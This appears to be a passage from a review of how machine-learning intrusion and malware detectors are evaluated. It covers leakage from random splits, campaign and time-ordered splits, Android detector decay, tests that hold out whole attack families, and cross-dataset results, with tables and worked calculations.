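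Eight of the 21 studies used meta-learning, which trains a model on many small practice tasks. Each task gives the model a few examples from each of several classes and has it classify further records from those classes. After enough practice, the model should adapt quickly to a new class. Some meta-learning methods compute a prototype, or typical point, for each class from its examples and assign a new record to the class with the nearest prototype.

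Of the 15 studies that reported an F1 score, 12 reached at least 0.9 on one dataset, but scores varied greatly. The six F1 scores reported on CIC-IDS2017, the most popular dataset, ranged from 0.673 to 0.995. In another study, a single method scored between 0.596 and 0.980 on three datasets. The studies used different numbers of classes and examples, and most did not publish accessible code, so the differences may have little to do with the learning methods.

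A simpler method can outperform a more elaborate one. Mirsadeghi and colleagues (2023), whose study the review covers, compared a random forest that gave extra weight to rare classes with a pair of neural networks designed to learn from one example. The random forest had higher precision on some attack classes.

These scores measure how well a detector adapts to a new attack after an analyst has labelled examples of it, not whether it would have raised an alarm before then. Roszeitis and colleagues excluded a study of zero-day attacks because it addressed a different problem. None of the 21 studies trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, so we don't know how well the methods work on an unfamiliar network.

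Five flows from one campaign, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, also provide only about as much information as 1.1 independent attacks. In CIC-IDS2017, the test flows will often come from the same run as the five examples, so a model could score well by recognising that run. A stricter test would take the examples from one campaign and the test flows from another.

An analyst can put a few labelled attacks and a new record into a language model's prompt, and the model can classify the record without further training. This avoids fitting a classifier to five flows, but any shortcut that the five flows share could still mislead the model. Only one study in the review by Roszeitis and colleagues relied mainly on a language model. In that study, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used conventional machine learning to detect anomalies in the traffic of internet-connected devices, then used the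 language model to help triage the incidents.

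## Splitting data so that the test does not repeat the training

To evaluate a detector, researchers divide data into a training set and a test set. If they assign each record at random, flows from the same campaign end up in both sets, and a detector can score well just by recognising campaigns from its training data. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that many intrusion datasets have no official split. Users make their own splits, often ignoring time, which can inflate the scores.

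### What a random split measures

If a random 80% of records go into the training set, a test flow from a campaign of m flows has a chance of about 0.2^(m − 1) of having none of the campaign's other flows in the training set. That chance is 4% for a campaign of three flows and about one in ten million for a campaign of 11.

A nearest-neighbour classifier shows the effect clearly because it only stores its training records. A dataset might contain 100 clearly different campaigns, each with 1,000 nearly identical flows. If each campaign is labelled as attack or normal traffic by coin toss, there is no pattern to learn. With a random split of the flows, the training set still contains a near copy of almost every test flow, so the classifier is close to 100% accurate. Its accuracy drops to about 50% when each campaign is placed entirely in the training set or the test set.

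Real labels do follow patterns, so the difference is usually smaller. The two CIC-IDS2017 records quoted earlier are a password-guessing flow (5.2 seconds, 1,022 bytes sent) and a harmless web connection (0.26 seconds, 207 bytes sent). If a later campaign used a faster tool whose connections lasted 0.4 seconds and sent 250 bytes, a nearest-neighbour classifier with only these two examples would label them harmless. It would still correctly classify further flows from the first campaign.

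Resampling before the split makes the leakage worse. If a developer copies each of 50 attacks 100 times and then splits the data at random, almost every attack in the test set has an exact copy in the training set. SMOTE can cause a similar problem by creating a training example partway between a training attack and a test attack. Developers should therefore split the data first and resample only the training set.

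### Near copies in malware benchmarks

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, measured how much near copies inflate the scores of classifiers that identify malware from images. Most of these images show each byte of a program as a grey or coloured dot. In most of the benchmarks, the classifier must name the malware family, a group of programs derived from the same code. In the official split of one benchmark, MaleVis, 50.6% of the test images had an exact or near copy in the training set.

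Benchmark makers usually remove duplicates by comparing file hashes, short fingerprints that change when any part of a file changes. This misses Android apps that contain the same code but have different signing certificates, because their hashes differ even though the images made from them are identical. In MalNet-Tiny, no two files had the same hash, yet 14.9% of the test images were identical to a training image.

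Larson and Leach then kept one image from each group of near copies and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell clearly on five of the seven benchmarks they tested:

| Classifier | Fall in accuracy on the five benchmarks, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Nearest neighbour | 16.8 to 33.8 |
| LightGBM on small thumbnails | 6.6 to 17.5 |
| ResNet-50, a neural network | 3.7 to 10.5 |

The neural network also learned almost nothing from the near copies. Adding them back to the training set made it up to 2.3 times as large but changed accuracy by less than 1.3 points, as long as none of them matched a test image. We would expect this from the effective number of examples.

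Near copies do not always inflate scores. On the Malimg benchmark, about a third of test images had a near copy in the training set, but removing the copies lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Malimg's families are probably easy to tell apart, since LightGBM reached 98.4% using thumbnails alone. The effect of near copies also depends on the form of the data. On the MOTIF collection, removing them lowered the image classifier's score by 10.5 points but did not lower the scores of classifiers that used a table of features from the same programs. Researchers therefore need to look for near copies in the data that the classifier receives.

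### Splitting by campaign, session or time

Three stricter splits keep related records together:

| Split | What it rules out | What can still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| By campaign | Recognising near copies from the same run | Peculiarities that several campaigns share, such as the attacking machine |
| By capture session or machine | Recognising one session's background traffic or one machine's settings | Peculiarities that sessions or machines share, such as the recording period |
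| By time | Learning from attacks and software that appeared after the test period began | A campaign that continues past the dividing date |

In Roy and Minu's study, splitting by session did not reveal the date shortcut. CIC-IDS2017 can hardly be split by attacking machine, because one machine launched most of the attacks.

A split by time comes closest to how an operator uses a detector, but its results are harder to interpret. Larson and Leach trained a network on MOTIF programs that had appeared by January 2020 and tested it on later ones. The network identified the correct family for 20.6% of the later programs, compared with 45.4% in random splits of the same size. The 25-point difference combines the effects of newer malware and fewer near copies, which made up 2.3% of test images in the time-ordered split and about 18% in the random splits.

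Stricter splits also leave fewer independent trials. If a family has two campaigns, holding out each in turn gives roughly two trials, however many flows the campaigns contain. Detecting both campaigns is compatible with a true detection rate of 22%.

A random split can still be useful when an analyst has labelled the first flows of a campaign and wants to find the rest, because the detector should then recognise near copies. Campos notes that researchers disagree about how to validate models on data that are correlated over time, and that some consider ordinary cross-validation reliable in practice. But a random split doesn't show how well a detector will recognise the next campaign.

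### Holding out whole campaigns

Campos compared random splits with campaign splits using four datasets: UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017, its successor CIC-IDS2018, and CNS-IDS2017, which is Liu and colleagues' corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Only UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 were split randomly, in two ways. The first used 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing. The second was stratified 10-fold cross-validation, which randomly divides the records into ten parts with the same mix of classes and tests on each part after training on the other nine. On CIC-IDS2017, a random forest that distinguished attacks from normal traffic had an F1 of 0.997 with the 70/30 split and 0.999 with cross-validation.

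For the stricter test, Campos trained random forests and XGBoost on all campaigns but one, tested them on the remaining campaign, and repeated this for each campaign. The table shows the best F1 across four limits on tree depth. Choosing the best result after the test makes these figures slightly optimistic.

| Dataset and task | Random forest, 70/30 split | Random forest, campaigns held out | XGBoost, campaigns held out |
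|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIC-IDS2017, attack or normal | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.596 |
| CIC-IDS2017, name the class | 0.998 | 0.082 | 0.506 |
| CNS-IDS2017, attack or normal | – | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| CNS-IDS2017, name the class | – | 0.826 | 0.896 |
| CIC-IDS2018, attack or normal | – | 0.767 | 0.580 |
| CIC-IDS2018, name the class | – | 0.236 | 0.288 |

On UNSW-NB15, the random forest still distinguished attacks from normal traffic with a balanced accuracy of 99.3%. When the models had to identify the specific class, balanced accuracy was 38.2% for the random forest and 25.4% for XGBoost. Only normal traffic and the "generic" attack class were consistently classified correctly. However, every attack class in this dataset has exactly four "campaigns", which suggests that the campaigns are sections of the recording rather than separate attacks. Similar attacks may therefore still have been in both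 the training and test sets.

The multi-class models recognised almost none of the flows from some attack families. On CIC-IDS2017, the multi-class model recognised none of the infiltration flows and 0.5% of the password-guessing flows. On CIC-IDS2018, XGBoost recognised 0.2% of the distributed denial-of-service flows. Training a separate XGBoost detector for that family raised the figure to 68.4%, but only half of its alarms were correct. The multi-class models may have labelled some of the unrecognised flows as other attacks, which would still have raised an alarm.

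The way Campos grouped the attacks explains part of the collapse. This test needs at least two campaigns per family, so Campos merged password guessing against two different services into one family, and port scans with infiltration into another. The merged infiltration family has 158,840 flows, but the original dataset has only 36 infiltration flows, so nearly all of them must be port scans. When the port scans were the test campaign, the model probably had only about 36 examples of a different attack to learn from. This is closer to testing on an unseen family than on a new campaign of a known one.

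The test that only distinguishes attacks from normal traffic also seems to include attack families absent from training. The published precision, detection rate and balanced accuracy for CIC-IDS2017 are consistent with each other only if the test included families with a single campaign, such as distributed denial of service. The F1 of 0.596 therefore covers both new campaigns of known families and entirely new families.

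The fall from 0.997 to 0.596 has other causes besides the split. For the stricter test, Campos also discarded many normal records from the training data, tuned the models and added XGBoost. Errors in the dataset matter too, since the same strict procedure gave an F1 of 0.949 on the corrected version. That version has three infiltration campaigns instead of two and includes only successful attacks, which may have made the task easier. A detector can therefore score well on new campaigns when the data are cleaner. But the published figures for the best model imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, so a network with a million normal flows a day would get about 3,000 false alarms.

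Results at different tree depths give some evidence of overfitting. When Campos let the random forest's trees grow from three levels to ten on CIC-IDS2018, precision rose from 87% to 98%, but the detection rate fell from 69% to 50%. Deeper trees can fit known campaigns more closely, which reduces false alarms but misses more of the next campaign. A higher alarm threshold could have a similar effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The random forest improved with depth on the original CIC-IDS2017.

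Campos also trained models on one of the CIC datasets and tested them on the other. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 detected 68% of attacks in CIC-IDS2018, but one trained on CIC-IDS2018 detected only 40% of attacks in CIC-IDS2017. The false-positive rates implied by the published figures are about 11% and 8%, respectively. The F1 scores, 0.776 and 0.459, are not directly comparable because Campos had discarded most of the normal traffic in CIC-IDS2018, so attacks made up more than half of that test set, which raises precision. XGBoost did worse in both directions, with F1 scores of 0.381 and 0.274. In multiclass tests, balanced accuracy never exceeded 29%.

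Public datasets rarely identify campaigns, so Campos had to approximate some of them by day. A family recorded in a single campaign can't have its own class in this kind of test, because holding out that campaign leaves no examples for training. Better methods can't solve this without more recordings.

### Time order and a realistic share of malware

Studies of Android malware provide the best-known evidence for splitting by time, because public collections record when each app appeared. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

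- Every app in the training data is older than every app in the test data.
- The malware and harmless apps in each test period come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test matches its share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

They credit the first rule to earlier researchers. The second prevents a classifier from distinguishing malware from harmless apps by the version of Android they were written for, which it can do if the malware is older.

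The third rule matters because F1 depends on the base rate. A detector with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.59 when 10% of apps are malware, but 0.75 when 90% are.

To summarise how a detector ages, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate its score in each test period and take the area under the resulting curve. For scores f₁, f₂, …, f_N in N successive months, the area under time (AUT) is

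AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1})/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

If F1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in three successive months, the AUT is 0.525. A detector that scores 0.525 every month has the same AUT, so researchers also need to look at the monthly scores.

Pendlebury and colleagues tested two published detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in how an app calls Android functions. With 10% malware in the training and test data, the F1 scores were as follows:

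| Detector | 10-fold cross-validation | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Cross-validation usually puts at least one example of each malware family into the training data, while a detector in real use also has to classify families that appeared after its training. The time-ordered detectors were also trained on only one year of data instead of most of the data from three years, which probably explains some of the decline. With 90% malware in both the training and test data, the time-ordered scores were 0.94 and 0.96, so this unrealistic share of malware would have hidden the problem.

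In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps and four years of test data. They compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. In cross-validation, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84. After training on 2014 data alone, their AUT in each later year was as follows:

| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---:|---:|
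| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Drebin's main problem over the four years was missed malware. Its precision averaged 75%, but its detection rate averaged only 39%. Raising the share of malware in its training data from about 10% to 55% increased the detection rate to 54%, but precision fell to 49% and false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053. The AUT for F1 barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.51, so rebalancing did little to offset the effects of age. Kan and colleagues found less change over time in Windows and PDF malware, so the size of the Android decline may not apply to other kinds of malware.

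### Android detectors tested up to 2025

Newer studies follow the decline for longer. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 from the same years. Both omit 2015. The first two rows of the table show average F1 scores for LightGBM using information from the apps' files. The third row adds the apps' behaviour when run and the structure of their function calls. The last row uses a method from Chen and colleagues that retrains a detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps.

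| Dataset and method | Same or next year | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LAMDA, trained on 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| McNdroid, trained on 2013 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| McNdroid, with behaviour and function calls | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| McNdroid, with monthly retraining | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Monthly retraining helped much more than adding features, but it required analysts to keep labelling apps and did not stop the decline.

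In the LAMDA test, the share of malware that LightGBM missed rose from about 2% to 64%, while the false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. A lower alarm threshold could recover some of the missed malware, but the average AUROC also fell, from 0.996 to 0.78, so the model had become worse at ranking malware above benign software. The decline was uneven. Scores were higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and the late scores had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

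Both datasets contain more malware than TESSERACT's third rule allows. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but about 37% of the final collection is malware. If malware made up 10% of apps and the average error rates stayed the same, LightGBM's F1 would fall from about 0.88 to 0.49, which is a smaller decline than the published one but still large.

New families explain part of the problem. Of the 1,380 families in LAMDA, only ten appear in every year covered up to 2024. But known families also change. *AndroTruth* (2025) describes a test on later samples from families that were all in the training data. One classifier named the correct family for only 11.5% of samples when the data were split at 2020, and 29.9% when they were split at 2022. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) gives the example of ransomware that once encrypted files directly but may start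 injecting its code into another program to do so, which makes it behave very differently even though its purpose is the same.

*Moirae* (2026) reports a system of AI agents that avoided most of this decline without training on a set of malware examples. The system's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. The agents still missed about 23% of malware in 2021. The comparison may also break the rule on time order if the agents rely on general-purpose models trained on text written after 2021, since that text may include information about the malware in the test.

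### Errors in leading security papers

Such problems were also common in the 30 security papers that Arp and colleagues examined. Data snooping, the use of training information that would not be available in practice, was present in 57% of the papers and at least partly present in 73%. One example is training on malware newer than the test samples.

Arp and colleagues looked for ten problems in security papers and found at least three in every paper. In 60% of the papers, or 90% counting partial cases, the data did not adequately represent the real security problem. Ten percent of the papers used the test data to choose settings, such as the alarm threshold. These figures show how common the problems were, but not how much each one inflated a paper's results.

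## Testing on unseen attack families and other networks

A detector that recognises new campaigns of known families may still miss an unfamiliar kind of attack. Researchers test for this by removing a whole attack family from the training data, or by running the detector on data from another network. A poor result on another network is harder to explain because the normal traffic also changes, and often so does the program that computes the features, whereas removing a family changes only the attacks in the training data.

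### The leave-one-family-out test

The test works as follows:

1. Remove every record of one attack family from the training data.
2. Train the detector on normal traffic and the remaining families.
3. Score a separate set of normal records, and set the threshold so that a fixed share of them, such as 1%, raises an alarm.
4. Measure the share of the removed family that the detector flags.
5. Put the family back, remove another one, and repeat.

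Researchers have to reset the threshold after each retraining because every model scores records on its own scale. They set it using only normal records, since an operator facing a new kind of attack has no examples of it. Splitting individual flows at random distorts the results less in this test than in an ordinary one, because no flow from the removed family can reach the training data.

Zaro applied this test to the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 with a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks. The first network, a 1D-CNN, slides small filters along the list of features. The second, an FT-Transformer, relates the features to each other with the attention mechanism used in language models. All four detectors used the same number of features, 82, which excluded addresses, ports and times. Zaro left out the infiltration and Heartbleed attacks because they had too few flows, and ran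 everything five times with different random samples.

With all six families in the training data, each detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows the detection rates for each family when it was missing from training, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals over the five runs:

| Family removed | Test flows per run | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
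|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Denial of service | 5,000 | 98.8 ± 0.7 | 97.9 ± 1.0 | 4.3 ± 6.1 | 3.8 ± 2.3 |
| Distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1 ± 39.6 | 9.7 ± 0.9 | 5.8 ± 2.7 | 6.9 ± 1.5 |
| Brute force | 2,080 | 57.3 ± 2.2 | 4.2 ± 10.4 | 0 ± 0 | 2.3 ± 6.0 |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0 ± 3.0 | 20.6 ± 40.2 | 28.5 ± 48.2 | 17.6 ± 49.0 |
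| Web attack | 32 | 58.8 ± 42.8 | 8.7 ± 4.3 | 16.3 ± 15.4 | 6.2 ± 2.7 |
| Average | – | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

Distributed denial of service was the only family that every detector caught, probably because it resembles ordinary denial of service, which was still in the training data. But the neural networks missed about 96% of ordinary denial-of-service flows after training on the distributed kind. This may be because CIC-IDS2017 contains ordinary denial-of-service attacks from four tools and distributed attacks from only one, so the ordinary attacks vary more. Over the other five families, the neural networks' detection rates averaged only 11% and 7%.

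XGBoost's average also depends on which families are included and how they are weighted. It is 40.2% over all six families, 53.0% over the four largest, and 70.0% when families are weighted by their number of test flows. The last figure mostly measures how well XGBoost detects the two denial-of-service families.

For some families, detection depended heavily on which flows were sampled for training. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. Zaro draws no conclusions about botnets or web attacks individually, because they have so few test flows. Even the narrow intervals in the table may understate the uncertainty, since all five runs sampled from the same recorded campaigns. Six families are also a small sample of what new families might look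 like.

### Later traffic and a second dataset

Random sampling can still put near copies of the same normal traffic in the training and test sets. Zaro therefore repeated the test with the data split by time, for every detector except the FT-Transformer. The earliest 70% of each family and of the normal traffic went into the training pool, and the latest 30% went into the test pool. Average detection of removed families fell from 76.2% to 69.6% for the random forest, from 40.2% to 37.2% for XGBoost, and from 25.8% to 18.2% for the 1D-CNN.

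The false-positive rate also rose above its 1% target, to between 1.4% and 1.6%, even though the later normal traffic came from the same week and network. On a network with a million normal flows a day, that would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms a day.

Zaro then ran the test on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS2017, with three runs for each detector. All three again caught at least 99.9% of known attacks, while the detection rates for removed families, in percent, were as follows:

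| Family removed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Denial of service | 99.9 | 99.3 | 6.0 |
| Distributed denial of service | 100 | 94.3 | 40.6 |
| Port scan | 44.5 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Brute force | 100 | 100 | 7.3 |
| Botnet | 100 | 99.9 | 67.0 |
| Web attack | 55.7 | 14.5 | 38.8 |
| Average | 83.3 | 71.0 | 28.5 |

The tree-based detectors did much better here, although port scans and web attacks remained difficult. XGBoost caught all the brute-force flows, compared with 4% on CIC-IDS2017. Whether a detector catches an unseen family therefore depends on how the attacks were carried out and which other attacks are in the training data, as well as on the family's general type.

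These results are closer to a more favourable finding that Zaro cites. Sarhan and colleagues (2021) also held out attack classes, and found that detectors caught most of them but failed on certain groups.

### Detectors trained only on normal traffic

If supervised classifiers miss new attack families because they focus on known ones, a model of normal traffic might do better. Zaro trained two such models, an autoencoder and an isolation forest, and set their thresholds to give the same 1% false-positive rate. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to records that it can separate from the rest in a few splits.

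| Family | Isolation forest, detection | Isolation forest, AUROC | Autoencoder, detection | Autoencoder, AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Denial of service | 0.3% | 0.884 | 4.7% | 0.855 |
| Distributed denial of service | 0% | 0.883 | 0.6% | 0.959 |
| Port scan | 61.0% | 0.973 | 17.9% | 0.974 |
| Brute force | 0% | 0.867 | 0% | 0.886 |
| Botnet | 1.7% | 0.747 | 4.5% | 0.780 |
| Web attack | 0% | 0.915 | 0% | 0.951 |
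| Average | 10.5% | 0.878 | 4.6% | 0.901 |

On average, both models did worse than all four supervised detectors. Normal traffic includes many odd but harmless flows, and at a 1% false-positive rate an attack has to look stranger than 99% of normal records to be detected. Port scans were an exception. The isolation forest caught 61.0% of them, more than any supervised detector did on average after training without port scans.

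### Why AUROC can stay high

The isolation forest and the autoencoder had almost the same AUROC on port scans (0.973 and 0.974), but the isolation forest caught more than three times as many scans at the chosen threshold. AUROC was also misleading for the tree-based detectors. On removed families, XGBoost averaged 0.966 and the random forest averaged 0.963, yet the random forest caught nearly twice as many attacks.

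A short calculation shows how little AUROC says about one threshold. Suppose a detector has a detection rate D at a false-positive rate f. The ROC curve never falls as the false-positive rate rises, so the area under it must satisfy

D(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − D).

At a false-positive rate of f = 0.01, a detector that catches nothing can still have an AUROC of 0.99. XGBoost's AUROC of 0.949 on the port scans it mostly missed is compatible with any detection rate between 0% and about 96% at that false-positive rate. The part of the ROC curve below a 1% false-positive rate covers only a hundredth of its width, so it barely affects the total area.

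### What makes an unseen family detectable

A supervised detector might catch a new attack family because it resembles the attacks in the training data, or because it differs clearly from normal traffic. Sarhan and colleagues' results support the first explanation, since the groups their detectors missed had features very different from those of the training attacks. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (Alalawi, 2026) reached the other conclusion, finding that the family whose detection suffered most when left out of training was the one hardest to separate from normal traffic, not the one least like the other attacks.

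A simple model suggests that both conditions matter. Suppose normal traffic and the new family form Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let δ be the distance between their centres, and let θ be the angle between the direction from normal traffic to the new family and the direction that the detector learned from known attacks. A linear detector with a 1% false-positive rate places its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average normal score, so its detection rate is

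Φ(δ cos θ − 2.33).

The table compares this detector with an anomaly detector that uses only a record's distance from the centre of normal traffic, assuming 82 features:

| Distance of the new family from normal traffic, δ | Linear detector, same direction as known attacks | Linear detector, 60° away | Linear detector, 90° away | Anomaly detector |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 37% | 9% | 1% | 2% |
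| 5 | >99% | 57% | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | >99% | >99% | 1% | >99% |

A new attack family can be very unlike the known attacks and easy to catch, as long as it lies further from normal traffic in a similar direction. But if it differs from normal traffic only in features the detector has learned to ignore, the detector will miss it, however large the difference is.

Zaro's results are consistent with this. Distributed denial of service did not look unusual enough for the isolation forest, but the supervised detectors had learned the relevant features from ordinary denial of service. Port scans differed more from normal traffic, but apparently in features that the supervised detectors had not learned to use from the other attacks. Poor separability can't be the whole explanation in Zaro's data, because the random forest caught virtually every attack in all six families once they were in its training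 data.

Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security*, found the same dependence on familiar features in an industrial network. They used 274,628 packets from a gas pipeline's control system, with 35 types of attack in seven categories. When they removed malicious changes to the system's settings from the training data, a random forest's detection rate for those attacks fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. When they removed attacks that send malicious function codes, which tell a device what operation to perform, it still detected all of them. These attacks use codes that never appear in normal operation, and so do the scanning attacks that remained in the training data.

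They also trained detectors on one category at a time to see which known attacks helped with which new ones. Two of the categories involve false sensor readings. A random forest trained on only the simpler category caught 55.0% of the more complex one. Adding the other five categories to its training data raised this only to 55.8%, so almost all of the ability to catch the new category came from the one similar category.

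Detection also carried over in only one direction between some similar attacks. In one attack, the false pressure values were mostly within the normal range, such as 7.52, while in two related attacks they were impossible, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹. A random forest trained on the subtle attack also caught a considerable share of the extreme ones, but training on the extreme ones did not help it detect the subtle one. Kus and colleagues used a single dataset and did not fix the false-positive rate, but their individual comparisons show which features carry over from one attack to another.

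Alalawi's study also shows that a detector can be confident about attacks it misses. Alalawi trained three ordinary classifiers on NSL-KDD, whose official test set contains new attack types, and on UNSW-NB15, whose test set has the same categories as its training set. Another classifier could clearly tell the training records from the official test records in both datasets, so the data had shifted in both. On NSL-KDD, the average gap between the classifiers' confidence and their accuracy rose from less than 1 percentage point on held-back training data to between 17 and 21 points on the official test set. On UNSW-NB15, the gap was between 2.5 and 6.8 points.

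The classifiers often labelled the new attacks in NSL-KDD as normal with high confidence, so an operator can't find such attacks by looking for uncertain decisions. Zaro's study tested a simple open-set method that also flags low-confidence decisions, which may be why it raised average detection for XGBoost but lowered it for the random forest. Alalawi removed most of the confidence error by adjusting the probabilities with about 100 labelled records from the new data. This requires labelled examples from the changed traffic, so it doesn't help when a new attack first appears.

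### Slightly altered attacks are a different test

Some researchers test detectors on slightly altered versions of known attacks and treat the results as evidence about zero-day attacks. Zaro originally planned to do this, and added the removed families only to check that the altered attacks behaved like new ones. They did not:

| Detector | Detection of altered known attacks, worst result | Average detection of unseen families |
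|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

An altered attack stays close to the original, so a detector catches it if the known attacks score far enough above the threshold. In the linear model above, suppose a known attack scores 5 and the threshold is 2.33. Altering the attack by one standard deviation can lower its score by at most 1, to 4, which still raises an alarm. A new family can be far from any known attack, and its average score can be zero.

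Scores on altered attacks did not reliably show which detector to choose, either. The two tree-based detectors had the same score on altered attacks, but the random forest caught almost twice as many attacks from unseen families as the other. The tree-based detectors did better than the neural networks on both tests, but four detectors are too few to establish a general relationship.

Zaro also created artificial records by averaging attacks from two known families. The detectors caught 71% to 95% of these, again far more than they caught from most unseen families. These averages are therefore also a poor substitute for attacks from a new family, for the same reason that SMOTE can't supply unfamiliar attacks.

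### Training on one network and testing on another

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on data from one network and test it on data from another. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, did this with CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using the original version of each dataset and a version with corrected features. They tested a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

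Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the predicted and true labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for guessing, and negative if the predictions tend to be the wrong way round. When training and test records came from the same dataset, the average MCC was 0.95. The results across datasets were much worse:

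| Training and test data | LDA, MCC | Random forest, MCC | XGBoost, MCC | AUROC of all four classifiers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 to 2018, original features | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.59–0.82 |
| 2018 to 2017, original features | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.58–0.85 |
| 2017 to 2018, corrected features | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.53–0.65 |
| 2018 to 2017, corrected features | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50–0.92 |

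The average MCC across datasets was 0.27. Cantone and colleagues reported 0.29 because they counted the negative value as positive. Half of the AUROC values were above 0.7, so many of the classifiers still ranked attacks above normal traffic more often than not. Cantone and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they describe most of the cross-dataset results as no better than chance.

LDA had the lowest MCC of the four classifiers within each dataset, but it also had the best cross-dataset result, 0.60. A simple boundary may be less able to fit the peculiarities of one recording. But LDA also had the worst cross-dataset result, so simplicity alone does not reliably prevent overfitting.

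The number of features had a clearer effect. Scores within a dataset improved as Cantone and colleagues added features, but across datasets, the best result in 11 of 16 experiments came from using only three to five. A single feature was enough for an average MCC of about 0.70 within a dataset, which suggests that the attacks in each recording are very uniform. In *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026) also varied the number of features when testing classifiers on unseen attacks. They argue that near-perfect benchmark results lose much of their value when detectors encounter such attacks, and propose seven criteria for evaluation.

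### Accuracy below 40%

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, tested a larger change of setting, between UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. A random forest trained and tested on the same dataset had an accuracy of 95.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. When it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, its accuracy was 38.1%. When it was trained on TON_IoT and tested on UNSW-NB15, its accuracy was 39.5%.

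These scores are worse than guessing. The published precision and detection rate imply that the forest trained on UNSW-NB15 flagged 38% of the attacks in TON_IoT and about 62% of the normal records. The forest trained on TON_IoT flagged 53% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15 and about 84% of the normal records. In both cases, the patterns the forest had learned to associate with attacks were more common in normal traffic on the new network.

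Five of the six cross-dataset results were below 40%. The exception was logistic regression trained on UNSW-NB15, which had an accuracy of 77.8% and a detection rate of 99.8% on TON_IoT. Its published scores imply that it also flagged nearly every normal record, so it did not transfer successfully. About 78% of the test records were attacks, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have had about the same accuracy.

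Part of the decline may come from the experiment's setup. The two datasets share only seven features, including duration, protocol and the numbers of packets and bytes. Hossain and colleagues used only these features across datasets but all available features within each dataset. Without a test within each dataset using the same seven features, we can't tell how much accuracy the classifiers lost from having fewer features. They also converted protocols and services to numbers. If they did this separately for each dataset, the same number could stand for different services.

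### Normal traffic changes too

An anomaly detector trains without attacks, so it might seem better suited to a change of network. Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues, in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*, tested this with four detectors trained on normal traffic from CIC-IDS2017 or CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Besides an autoencoder and an isolation forest, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which reconstructs records from a few combinations of features, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal records. The table shows the AUROC:

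| Detector | Trained and tested on 2017 | Trained on 2018, tested on 2017 | Trained and tested on 2018 | Trained on 2017, tested on 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PCA | 0.937 | 0.634 | 0.849 | 0.666 |
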